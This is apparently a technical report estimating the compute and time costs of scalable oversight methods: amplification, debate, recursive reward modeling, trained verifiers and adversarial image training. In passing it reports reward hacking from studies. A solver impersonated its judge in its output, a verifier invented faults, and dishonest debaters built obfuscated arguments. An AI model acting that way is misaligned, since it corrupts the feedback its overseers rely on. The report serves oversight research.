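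Experiments with people show that splitting a task poorly can add a lot of work. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes a 2018 project in which 103 programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming problems. Each programmer received only the problem and the notes and code from earlier turns. They started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work, although one programmer alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Some spent their whole turn reading the notes. In the longest chain, a mistake in one line of code persisted to the last of 41 programmers.

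That is 12 hours of work per solved problem, but this figure exaggerates the overhead because most of the time went into problems that players left unfinished, and few players had experience with the format. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay work was probably less efficient. AI models would face a comparable problem if their notes got longer at every step, since each call would use more of its compute on reading.

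Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied task decomposition, tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review. An expert supported each claim with quotations, either directly or through subclaims, and another expert chose quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the whole argument passed only if every step passed.

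Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Accuracy was 65 percent with quotations alone and 69 percent with subclaims. Adding subclaims required 1,552 judgments instead of 344, about 4.5 times as many, and Ought could not tell whether it had improved accuracy. The researchers also chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and other rules brought accuracy with subclaims down to 55 percent. Many mistakes occurred because the important evidence was spread across the review and would not fit into a short quotation. Deeper trees might solve this, but Ought did not try any.

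The amount of compute amplification needs depends on how much easier the subquestions are than the original question. If the model can directly answer questions a tenth as hard as the developer's question, four levels of splitting are enough when each split halves the difficulty, but 22 are needed when each split reduces it by only 10 percent. With distillation, the developer has to train through 22 levels instead of 4, which could mean 5.5 times as much training. Without distillation, a five-way tree grows from 781 questions to about 3 quadrillion. If the subquestions are no easier than the original, amplification does not work with any amount of compute.

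| Cause | How the multiplier grows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | With the logarithm of tree size if every answer must be right; possibly not at all if training only needs targets better than the model | Meyerson and colleagues confirmed that voting works over a million steps; running only |
| Errors that copies share | No number of votes is enough; the developer needs a better model or another kind of check | More repeated errors than independence predicts in the Hanoi run; running only |
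| Wider range of subquestions | Not at all if one skill serves every level, linearly with depth if each level needs its own training, exponentially if each branch does | Wu and colleagues found that one part of the tree was enough for book summaries; training |
| Repeated training rounds | Linearly with depth if each new level sends training back to all earlier ones | Wu and colleagues saw gains from returning to the lowest level but did not measure the growth; training |
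| Answers the model cannot learn in one pass | Exponentially with the number of levels left undistilled | About 220 calls to prepare one top-level input for a book; training |
| Poor splits | Linearly with the extra levels if distillation works, exponentially if it does not | Low efficiency in the relay and 4.5 times as many judgments for little or no gain in Ought's experiment; human participants only |

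## What it costs to train by debate

Amplification needs an answer to every subquestion that goes into a training target. A debate follows a single path through the tree of subquestions, because the debaters keep narrowing the argument to a point they disagree on. The compute and time needed for debate therefore depend less on the size of the tree than on the length of each debate and the number of debates a model needs before it argues well.

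### Counting one debate

If two debaters each write L tokens in each of R rounds, they generate 2 × R × L tokens, compared with L for a single answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses three rounds. With three rounds and 500 tokens per statement, the debaters write 3,000 tokens instead of 500, and the judge has to read them all.

The debaters have to read as well. If they speak at the same time in each round, each one reads two of its opponent's statements before writing its last. Each copy of the model then processes 2,500 tokens, 1,500 of its own and 1,000 of its opponent's. The two copies together process 5,000, ten times as many as a single answer requires. For R rounds the ratio is

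4R − 2.

Training on these tokens does not change the multiplier, because debate and ordinary reinforcement learning both use four forward passes' worth of compute per token. Including a judge of the same size that reads each text once lowers the multiplier only from 10 to 9.2, because a baseline that relies on a model's verdicts needs a judge too. Inefficient software has a larger effect, raising the multiplier from 10 to 12 if debaters reprocess the whole transcript before every new statement instead of storing earlier results.

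Twenty rounds give a ratio of 78. If each round goes one level deeper into the argument tree, the cost grows in proportion to recursion depth.

Long documents and private reasoning, both common in real tasks, reduce the ratio. If the question comes with a 10,000-token document, each debater reads it once, as a single answerer would, so three rounds take about 2.4 times as much compute as one answer. Private reasoning lowers the ratio because the opponent doesn't read it. If the model reasons for 2,000 tokens before each 500-token statement, the ratio falls from 10 to 6.8.

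Debate between copies of one model is a form of self-play. Each verdict scores both sides, so all six statements in a three-round debate can train the same model. Excluding the judge, the debate takes as much compute as 40 forward passes over a 500-token answer, or 6.7 per statement. A single answer takes 4, so the compute multiplier per training example is 1.7. If the model trained against a frozen opponent, the debate would take 25 passes and yield only three examples, for a multiplier of 2.1.

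The multiplier of 1.7 holds only if training on a rebuttal improves the model as much as training on an answer. Developers may need only the opening answers, which are two of the six statements. If training on rebuttals did not improve the opening answers, the multiplier would be 5.

### The work an honest debater has to do

These counts assume a debater can produce a good statement in L tokens. For hard problems, finding the right statement may take much more work than writing it down.

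Irving and colleagues showed that a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate of polynomial length between perfect players. Polynomial here means at most some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out which player can force a win in Hex on a board of any size. No known method solves every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

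The result puts no useful limit on the debaters' computation. The judge reads a single line of argument, but a perfect player may have to consider every possible line, and the number of lines can double with each move.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set out to limit the work on both sides. Their theorem, in its informal version, covers any problem that a probabilistic algorithm (one that may make random choices) can solve in time T. For each such problem there is a debate protocol with three properties:

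- The honest strategy takes time O(T log T), which means at most a constant times T log T.
- The protocol asks for human judgment O(1) times, a number that does not grow with T.
- The honest strategy wins with significantly higher probability, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation.

The simplest version of the protocol repeatedly halves a program's run, as the prime-counting debate halves a range of numbers. One debater claims that the program will output 1 and states what its memory contains halfway through the run. The other picks the half it disputes, and they repeat the process on that half. For a run of T steps, about log T rounds narrow the dispute to a single step.

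The bound means that honest debate takes about log T times as much computation as solving the problem directly. If the hidden constant is 1, that is a factor of 10 for a thousand steps, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. The multiplier has no fixed upper limit, but it grows so slowly that this hardly matters.

The theorem's main condition is that T is the running time of a procedure that solves the problem, so a problem that takes the debaters a century to solve directly will take them at least as long to debate honestly by this method. Debate saves work only for the judge. The theorem allows for human judgments that vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave for future work both systematic errors in human judgment and arguments whose flaws no one can locate.

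### Arguments whose flaws are hard to find

In the halving protocol, the honest debater can rerun the program and find the wrong step. A dishonest debater that chooses how to break up the argument can make the error much harder to find. It might support a false claim with 1,000 subclaims, knowing that at least one must be false but not which one. An honest opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to say where the argument fails. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) gives the example of a simple arithmetic claim that a debater breaks into subclaims about prime numbers or discrete logarithms that can be extremely hard to check.

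An obfuscated argument can take far less work to make than to refute, which changes how much work training requires. Consider an argument with 1,000 subclaims, one of them flawed, where each subclaim takes one unit of work to write and 100 to check. An opponent who checks them in random order does about 50,000 units of work, on average, to answer an argument that took 1,000. An opponent who guesses finds the flaw in about one debate in 1,000 and would need about 700 debates for an even chance of finding it at least once. Training would reward the obfuscated argument in nearly all of those debates, so more training of the same kind would make the problem worse.

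In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a response. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a claim that a trusted judge can check. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, which it can do without knowing which subclaim is false.

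The debate still follows a single path, so the compute for one episode grows in proportion to depth. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the tree is six levels deep, the estimator gives 60 probabilities per episode, although the full tree has a million claims at its lowest level.

Guan and Hou list the assumptions behind the guarantee. The claim must be provable by breaking it down, through a polynomial number of levels, into subclaims the judge can check. The estimator must play a best response to the prover, meaning no other way of assigning probabilities would serve it better. The argument must also be stable, so that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't greatly change the verdict on the main claim.

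The stability requirement rules out many natural arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs all 1,000 subclaims to be true, and each is independently true with probability 99.9 percent. The conclusion then has a 37 percent chance of being true. At 99.99 percent per subclaim, that chance is 90 percent, yet an estimator could hardly tell the two cases apart. An honest prover has to find an argument whose conclusion stays about as likely when the subclaim probabilities are slightly off, such as one that rests on several independent lines of evidence. The guarantee does not help with true claims that have no such argument.

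### What can be checked and what can be learned

All of these results concern players who already know how to play well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves out the problem of learning to play well. The honest side may have a winning strategy, which makes the answer possible to certify, even if a model has no practical way to learn that strategy from verdicts.

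One study examines a repeated debate in which a Proposer gives a yes-or-no answer, a Responder argues against it, and both receive only the judge's verdict. The debaters do not know in advance how the judge reaches a verdict, so they have to learn this as they go. The study counts how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

In one example, the usual aim of winning as often as possible fails. The Proposer may have an argument that no reply can beat. A Responder that plans for the worst case assumes it will lose every round, so all its strategies are equally good by this measure, including one that lets errors pass. With probability one in four, the Proposer then starts with a wrong answer, gets away with it and repeats it forever. If the Responder instead minimises regret, the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5.

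In another example, even opponents who minimise regret can get half of all answers wrong for as long as the debates continue, while two debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But cooperating debaters must both already be trying to reach the right answer, which is much of what alignment training is supposed to achieve.

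A judge's errors can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes by the learner. On some problems, the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts raise that to a number proportional to d × k. If d is 10 and the judge is wrong in 10,000 of a million debates (1 percent), the learner could make on the order of 100,000 mistakes. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from occasional errors, the same number of errors would lead to about 10,000 mistakes.

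Lechner and colleagues constructed these worst cases to prove a point, and they counted mistakes rather than computation. Still, the cases show that the compute estimate must include the number of debates needed to reach a given skill. The multiplier for debate training is the relative compute per debate times the relative number of debates needed. The token count and the doubly-efficient theorem address only the compute per debate. No theorem bounds the number of debates a language model needs, so the evidence has to come from training runs.

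### Training runs

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave the first evidence that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Google DeepMind, in which one player solved problems and the other criticised the solutions (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). Guan and Hou tried prover-estimator debate.

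| | Arnesen and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters | A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, not trained further | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Task | Questions about stories the judge cannot read | Competition-style mathematics | Questions about long passages |
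| Format | Two rounds, both sides at once | One solution and one critique | Repeated splitting into subclaims |
| Reported scale | 15,024 pairs of speeches | No token or compute totals | 120 iterations for the largest model |
| Outcome | Judge accuracy up 4 percentage points | Best solver accuracy 74.7%, or 72.6% without a critic | No clear learning |

None of these projects reports measurements of how many times as much compute or time debate training takes as a baseline trained to the same skill. Guan and Hou describe baselines with matched token and compute budgets but give no results for them.

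Arnesen and colleagues generated data more efficiently by branching their debates. The side in training wrote two versions of its first speech and two follow-ups to each, so six speeches gave three pairs to compare. The stories were more than 10,000 tokens long. If the model reread the story for each speech, one pass over the final dataset would take more than 300 million tokens, nearly all of them from the stories.

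Averaged over the stages of training, the judge decided 77 percent of debates correctly. Its accuracy was 75 percent when it read two advocates who never saw each other's arguments, and 68 percent when it heard only one advocate. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal. Training an advocate to persuade the judge without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate.

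In the Google DeepMind experiment, the baseline was the same solver trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic. It soon learned to exploit the judge, for instance by inserting text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Debate largely prevented this. It raised peak accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, or 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and a solver trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the steady accuracy after the peak more important, because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

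The paper reports that debate took more training steps to reach its peak, but not how many more. Training was slower because the learning rate was cut to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and because only about half of each batch trained the solver.

The published description of the method allows a rough estimate. For each question, the system picked one role to train. To train the solver, the model wrote several solutions and one critique of each. To train the critic, it wrote one solution and several critiques. The estimate assumes eight attempts per question and critiques that take as many tokens as solutions, including private reasoning. It leaves out the judge and the text the critic reads. On these assumptions, a debate training step uses about 1.14 times as much compute as a baseline step. Since it trains on half as many solutions, it uses about 2.3 times as much compute per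 solution. If the lower learning rate also meant that the solver needed four times as many solutions, debate training would use about 9 times as much compute as the baseline. The actual figure could lie anywhere in this range, or outside it if the critiques were much shorter or practice at criticism improved the solutions.

In preliminary experiments, frozen critics did no better than the baseline. This suggests that the critic has to improve along with the solver, so developers can't save compute by leaving it untrained. Kenton and colleagues also had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, because without a limit the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. The limit applies only to what the judge sees, so it may save little compute if most of the tokens are private reasoning.

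More training made the baseline worse, so extra computation would not have brought it to the 74.7 percent accuracy that debate reached. This means no compute multiplier can be calculated at that accuracy. One can be calculated at the baseline's peak accuracy, but finding that peak required correct answers, which developers would not have for the tasks where they most need debate.

Guan and Hou's failure shows why equilibrium guarantees are a poor guide to how much compute and time training takes. Estimator accuracy hovered around 60 percent, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. Their 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations, or 48 minutes each, with no clear improvement. They also kept separate weights for the prover and the estimator, so they lost the savings of self-play. The models were small, the trees were shallow, and the prover's subclaims often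 had little to do with the original question, so the result is only weak evidence against prover-estimator debate with stronger models. The experiment also did not test obfuscated arguments.

### Whether extra rounds are worth paying for

One solution and one critique of the same length take about 3 times as many tokens as a solution alone, while three full rounds take 10 times as many. Several experiments suggest that the shorter format gives most of the benefit. Arnesen and colleagues found that the judge was as accurate after one round as after two. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested existing models on programming and logic puzzles and found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. It did not train the models, so it does not show whether practice at rebuttal helps a model learn.

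The critique itself helped in only three of the five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. When the critic is no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, the developer pays for extra tokens without getting a better reward signal.

A longer debate may be justified when the judge is weak, because extra work by the debaters can make up for some of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from adding a rebuttal with their usual judge. When they stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words, the rebuttal raised the solver's accuracy close to what it had reached with the usual judge and a single critique.

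Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) also found no significant difference between two and four turns on 100 school-level mathematics problems in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They note that these problems may be too simple to show one, since the original theory predicts that longer debates help only on harder problems. If harder problems need ten full rounds, the token ratio rises from 3 to 38.

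## The cost of reward models and model judges in recursive reward modeling

In debate, an opponent's objections help the judge. In recursive reward modeling, trained assistants do this job, so the developer has to train the assistants as well as the final agent. Leike and colleagues build up the assistants in steps:

1. A person rates attempts at a task that people can judge without help. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and an agent, A₁, learns by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model.
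2. The person rates attempts at a harder task with A₁'s help. These ratings train a reward model for a second agent, A₂.
3. A₂ helps the person judge a still harder task, and the process repeats.

One example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. An assistant checks whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper is clear, new and faithful to the results.

The reward model and the agent train at the same time, because agents learn to exploit a fixed reward model. Leike and colleagues show this with Atari games, where an agent's predicted score kept rising while its real score fell sharply.

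Running the assistants takes little compute, because they are used only when a person gives feedback. The reward model scores everything else. Suppose the person rates one rollout in 100, using 20 assistant calls that each take as much compute as the rollout. This adds 0.2 forward passes per rollout to the four that reinforcement learning needs, or 5 percent. As with distillation, this percentage does not grow with depth, because A₂ runs without A₁ once it is trained. Most of the overhead comes from training the assistants and scoring the rollouts.

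### Whether each level needs its own model

If every assistant is a separate model, the total training compute depends on how many assistants each agent needs and how much compute each assistant takes to train. The table gives this total relative to training the top agent alone. The top agent counts as one level.

| Assistants per agent | Training compute of each, relative to the agent it helps | 2 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
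|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | The same | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | A quarter | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | Half | 3 | 31 | 1,023 |

The multiplier stays below a fixed bound only if all of an agent's assistants together take less compute to train than the agent does. Leike and colleagues require each assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than the agent's, which reduces the compute each assistant needs. But they also require the assistants to cover every aspect of the task, because the agent might push any neglected aspect in a harmful direction. This increases the number of assistants, which the proposal doesn't limit.

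In the setup Hubinger analyses, one model plays every role, and each assistant is an earlier version of that model. The model still has to practise every role, but skills can carry over between roles, as they did between levels in OpenAI's book-summary experiment. A developer who wants a general model would probably train it to review papers and check code anyway, so that practice would be part of the baseline. Hubinger therefore says that training competitiveness depends on whether reward modeling can efficiently train one general model for a collection of poorly defined tasks.

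Today's language models are general enough that sharing one model among the agents is the natural choice. Even separate agents could start from the same pretrained model, so the multipliers in the table apply only to post-training. Leike and colleagues suggest training all the agents jointly so that each is trained on the work it will actually receive. The lower levels then have to keep training for as long as the top level changes, which uses more compute than training each level once.

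### Rollouts, updates and feedback

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the compute for reinforcement learning into three parts: generating rollouts, updating the model and computing the reward. With a program that checks answers, the third part is close to zero. A reward model with s times as many parameters as the model in training (the policy) adds s forward passes for each rollout it reads. The multiplier over a free reward is therefore

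1 + s/4.

A reward model of the same size gives a multiplier of 1.25, and one a tenth of the size gives 1.025.

Wilhelm and Kao trained small Qwen models on mathematics problems under fixed compute budgets and compared several kinds of reward. Some rewards came from simple rules, such as whether the final answer was correct. The reward that took the most compute came from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. This model had 7 billion parameters, while the policy had 3 billion.

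The runs that scored best on their own reward spent about 72 percent of their compute on updates with rule-based rewards and about 44 percent with the process reward model. This difference follows mostly from the compute formulas, so it is weak evidence about how to divide a compute budget. The experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and, by Wilhelm and Kao's estimate, cuts update compute by about 15 percent. With that reduction, the usual FLOP counts and one update on every generated token, their formulas give 72 percent without a reward model and 43 percent with one. Wilhelm and Kao warn against concluding that process reward models need less learning.

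On the same assumptions, the process reward model multiplies the compute per rollout by about 1.7, so a fixed compute budget allows 40 percent fewer rollouts. The resulting policy solved 71.4 percent of test problems on the first attempt, compared with 69.8 to 70.8 percent for the other rewards. With 500 test problems, its lead over the next best was about three problems, which could easily be due to chance. The better feedback may have roughly made up for having fewer rollouts, but the runs were small and few. They also used problems with known answers, whereas recursive reward modeling is meant for tasks where no rule can determine the reward.

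### Models held in memory

Reinforcement learning may already involve several models before a developer adds any assistants. A common older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses four:

- the policy
- a reward model
- a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training, which keeps the policy from drifting too far
- a value model, which predicts how well an unfinished rollout will turn out

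Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Wilhelm and Kao used, drops the value model. It generates several rollouts for the same question and compares each one with the group's average. Some newer versions also drop the reference model, and a program that checks answers can replace the reward model.

The table assumes that all the models are the same size. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and only running it takes 2. The 16 bytes hold the model's weights and the training algorithm's records. Both figures leave out the memory for the text being processed.

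| Method | Models | Bytes per policy parameter | Forward passes' worth of compute per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value, reference, reward | 36 | 9 |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy, reference, reward | 20 | 6 |
| GRPO without a reference model | Policy, reward | 18 | 5 |
| GRPO with a checking program and no reference model | Policy | 16 | 4 |

Adding a judge that reads each rollout once raises compute by 11 percent in the first row and 25 percent in the last. An alignment scheme therefore adds a larger percentage to total compute when the ordinary methods use less compute.

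An assistant that is no longer in training adds only 2 bytes of memory per parameter. Training five separate agents of 10 billion parameters at the same time would take about 800 gigabytes for the agents alone, compared with 160 gigabytes for one shared model. Sharing one model saves this memory even when every role needs as much training as before.

### Scores and written judgments

The simplest reward model reads a response and outputs one number. Others write out their reasoning before giving a score, which often makes their verdicts more accurate and easier to inspect. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects published comparisons of the two types. In two tests of one system, written judgments took about five times as long, for example 92.5 seconds per thousand responses instead of 18.7. The gap was more than 100-fold in another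 comparison. In two others, written judgments used about 900 and 1,100 output tokens, compared with one token for a score.

The largest ratios exaggerate the difference in compute, because both types of judge must first read the response. If the response is 1,000 tokens long, a judge that writes 900 tokens processes 1,900 in total, about 1.9 times as many as a judge that outputs one number. The difference in time is often larger because models generate tokens more slowly than they read them.

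Suppose a policy with 10 billion parameters generates a rollout of 1,000 tokens, and a judge of the same size reads it once and then writes a critique of the same length:

- generating the rollout: 2 × 10¹³ FLOP
- training on it: 6 × 10¹³ FLOP
- reading it: 2 × 10¹³ FLOP
- writing the critique: 2 × 10¹³ FLOP

The total is 12 × 10¹³ FLOP, which is 1.5 times the 8 × 10¹³ FLOP needed if the reward required no compute. The ratio falls to 1.2 if the baseline already uses a reward model of the same size that outputs one number. Training the judge once on everything it reads and writes adds another 12 × 10¹³ FLOP, which brings the total to 3 times the compute needed without a reward computation.

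With a fixed judge, the multiplier is 7.5 for a five-level scheme in which every level uses such critiques and needs as much training as the top one. It falls to 2.9 if each level needs half as much training as the one above, and stays at 1.5 if the baseline would have trained the model on all of these tasks anyway.

Liu and colleagues recommend scoring most responses with a reward model that uses little compute and saving written judgments for uncertain or important ones. If a reward model a tenth of the policy's size scores every rollout and the large judge critiques one in ten, the multiplier falls from 1.5 to about 1.08. This saving depends on the reward model identifying which rollouts need a closer look, and the policy may learn during training to produce bad rollouts that the reward model passes.

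Scoring individual steps can also waste compute. Some process reward models score all the steps in one pass, while others reprocess the solution from the beginning for each step. For a solution with 20 steps of equal length, reprocessing takes 10.5 times as many tokens, and the ratio grows linearly with the number of steps.

Training the reward model also takes compute. The reports that Liu and colleagues collected range from a few GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) to several thousand, though many papers do not report the figure. Generating the training data can take more compute than the training itself. For one process reward model, generating the data took 2,457 GPU-hours and training took about 120.

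Developers can sometimes reduce the cost of training a judge by using a fixed set of examples. *Aletheia* (2026) found that this nearly matched the best performance for a code verifier with 14 billion parameters, at $7.09 per training step. Reinforcement learning with fresh rollouts cost 5.2 times as much. But a judge trained once may become unreliable as the policy's responses change, and developers would then have to pay to retrain it repeatedly.

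### Measured time per training step

Feedback can take from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the kind of check. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a program that checks Sudoku moves took about 2.4 milliseconds per update. *JURY-RL* (2026) reports that a training step with known answers took about 100 seconds. Using a judge with 72 billion parameters added about 80 seconds, making the step 1.8 times as long. Checking formal proofs in the programming language Lean added about 200 seconds at first, but less as the system reused stored results. Both methods checked only the most common answer to each of 128 questions, so judging every rollout separately would take more work.

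*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judge has four roles, which share one 9-billion-parameter model. After each action, one role summarises how the screen changed and another identifies what the agent clicked. When the rollout ends, a third role reads these notes and, if it needs more evidence, sends questions about individual screenshots to the fourth. For a 50-step rollout, the notes alone take 100 model calls, though each covers at most two images.

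The researchers reduced the waiting time by making the notes while the computer carried out the agent's next actions, when the policy's chips would otherwise have been idle. The table gives seconds per round of interaction for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

| Timing of the judge's work | Total | Overhead | Time multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All after the rollout | 58.5 | 18.3 | 1.46 |
| Partly during the rollout | 48.8 | 7.9 | 1.19 |

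The overhead is the time not spent running the agent and its environment, and most of it is spent waiting for the judge. Running the judge during the rollout saves time but not computation, since the judge makes the same calls either way. This works only for parts of a judgment that do not depend on how the rollout ends.

The extra time appears to have produced better agents. Across six combinations of policy and task type, agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded on test tasks 3.3 percentage points more often than agents trained with hand-written rules, even though the tests also used hand-written rules to measure success. The standard error was 1.15 points, and each task type had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks. The experiment is good evidence that one model can fill several judging roles with a moderate increase in time. It does not test recursion, because the judge learned from the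 outputs of larger models and did not help train a stronger successor.

### Training a solver and a verifier together

A fixed judge may fall behind as the policy improves, so some projects train both. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, alternated between training a small verifier and a larger prover on school mathematics. In each round, the verifier learned to recognise correct solutions among those written by a mix of earlier provers. The prover then trained in a helpful or a "sneaky" role, with equal probability. It earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role.

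In prover-verifier training, only half the rollouts train the helpful role, which roughly doubles the compute per helpful solution. If the verifier is a tenth of the prover's size and both reads and trains on every solution once, the multiplier rises to 2.2. It would be lower if practice in the sneaky role also improved the helpful one. The training made solutions easier for people to check but less accurate than those of a prover trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Because of it, the 2.2 multiplier does not compare equally accurate provers.

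Later projects use one model as both solver and verifier. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains a model both to solve problems and to say whether its own solutions are correct. *V₁* (2026) reuses the solutions from each training step and makes one extra model call for each pair it compares. If eight solutions form four pairs and each judgment is as long as a solution, training on the comparisons raises compute by a factor of 2.5. Sharing a model also creates a new risk, because the solver can learn to produce answers that are easy to judge. When the verifier was trained on pairs of wrong solutions, the solver could drift towards empty or obviously wrong answers, which earned the verifier a high reward.

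DeepSeek's system for mathematical proofs comes closest to recursive reward modeling. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts first scored proofs, and a verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing faults, so the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults were real. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The proof generator started from the verifier's weights and learned to write a proof and then assess it, and was rewarded for both.

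If proofs, assessments and judgments are all the same length, this takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training on proofs alone with a reward that takes no compute to calculate. That baseline is hypothetical, because no program can score proofs written in ordinary language.

As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to check, and a single analysis could miss a real fault. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier analyse each new proof several times, and they checked every reported fault with several meta-verifications. If eight analyses all report faults and each is checked four times, one proof requires 40 written judgments. This procedure entirely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training. When testing the finished system, the researchers also used more verification for harder problems: 8 analyses per proof for problems at the level of a national school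 league, 32 for problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 64 in their most intensive search on competition problems.

The number of analyses needed grows quickly as faults get harder to see. The table gives the number needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a fault, assuming that analyses succeed or fail independently. The multiplier applies if a judge the same size as the policy reads every rollout once and writes that many analyses of it, each as long as the rollout.

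| Chance that one analysis finds the fault | Analyses needed | Multiplier over a free reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 29 | 8.5 |
| 2% | 149 | 38.5 |

DeepSeek's method avoids running repeated analyses on every rollout. The repeated analyses produce training data for the verifier, which then learns to find in one attempt what previously took many. If one rollout in 50 receives 149 analyses and the rest receive one critique each, the multiplier is about 2.2 instead of 38.5, not counting the verifier's training. As with amplification, the saving depends on distillation working.

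## Adversarial training of image classifiers

In recursive reward modeling, judges look for faults in whatever the model happens to produce. Adversarial training adds a deliberate search for failures. Researchers have timed this search on image classifiers for years, so the longest record of how much it multiplies training time comes from that field.

An attacker can easily make an image classifier label a photograph of a horse as a dog by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it still labels correctly under attack. A standard test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier that labelled 95 percent of the test images correctly, but none of them after an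 attack.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that keep the average loss L, a measure of error, as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this objective:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the image, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the data. In most CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker may move each colour value by at most ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer minimisation trains the model to label the changed images correctly.

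No known method finds the worst change efficiently in a large network, so developers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It works out in which direction each colour value should move to raise the loss, and moves all of them by the full ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the directions after each one. If a step of size α carries any value outside the allowed range, PGD moves it back to the edge:

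δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(gradient), −ε, ε)

The compute needed for adversarial training depends on how many steps a good attack takes. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which would mean that a small, fixed number of steps is enough. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46 percent accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

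### Counting the attack steps

Each PGD step needs a forward pass to calculate the loss and a backward pass to find out how each pixel affects it, which together take about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that K attack steps plus the update itself take roughly as much computation as K + 1 ordinary updates, or 8 when K is 7. They cite two earlier projects on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Attacks of 10 and 30 steps made training take 11 and 31 times as much computation, and the 30-step project needed 128 graphics chips.

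As a FLOP count, K + 1 is somewhat too high. An attack does not need the parameter changes that make up half the work of a backward pass, so one attack step takes as much compute as two forward passes instead of three. The multiplier is then

(2K + 3) / 3 = 1 + 2K/3.

The table compares both formulas with the training times Shafahi and colleagues report. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10.

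| Attack steps | K + 1 | 1 + 2K/3 | Measured time multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 (CIFAR-100) |
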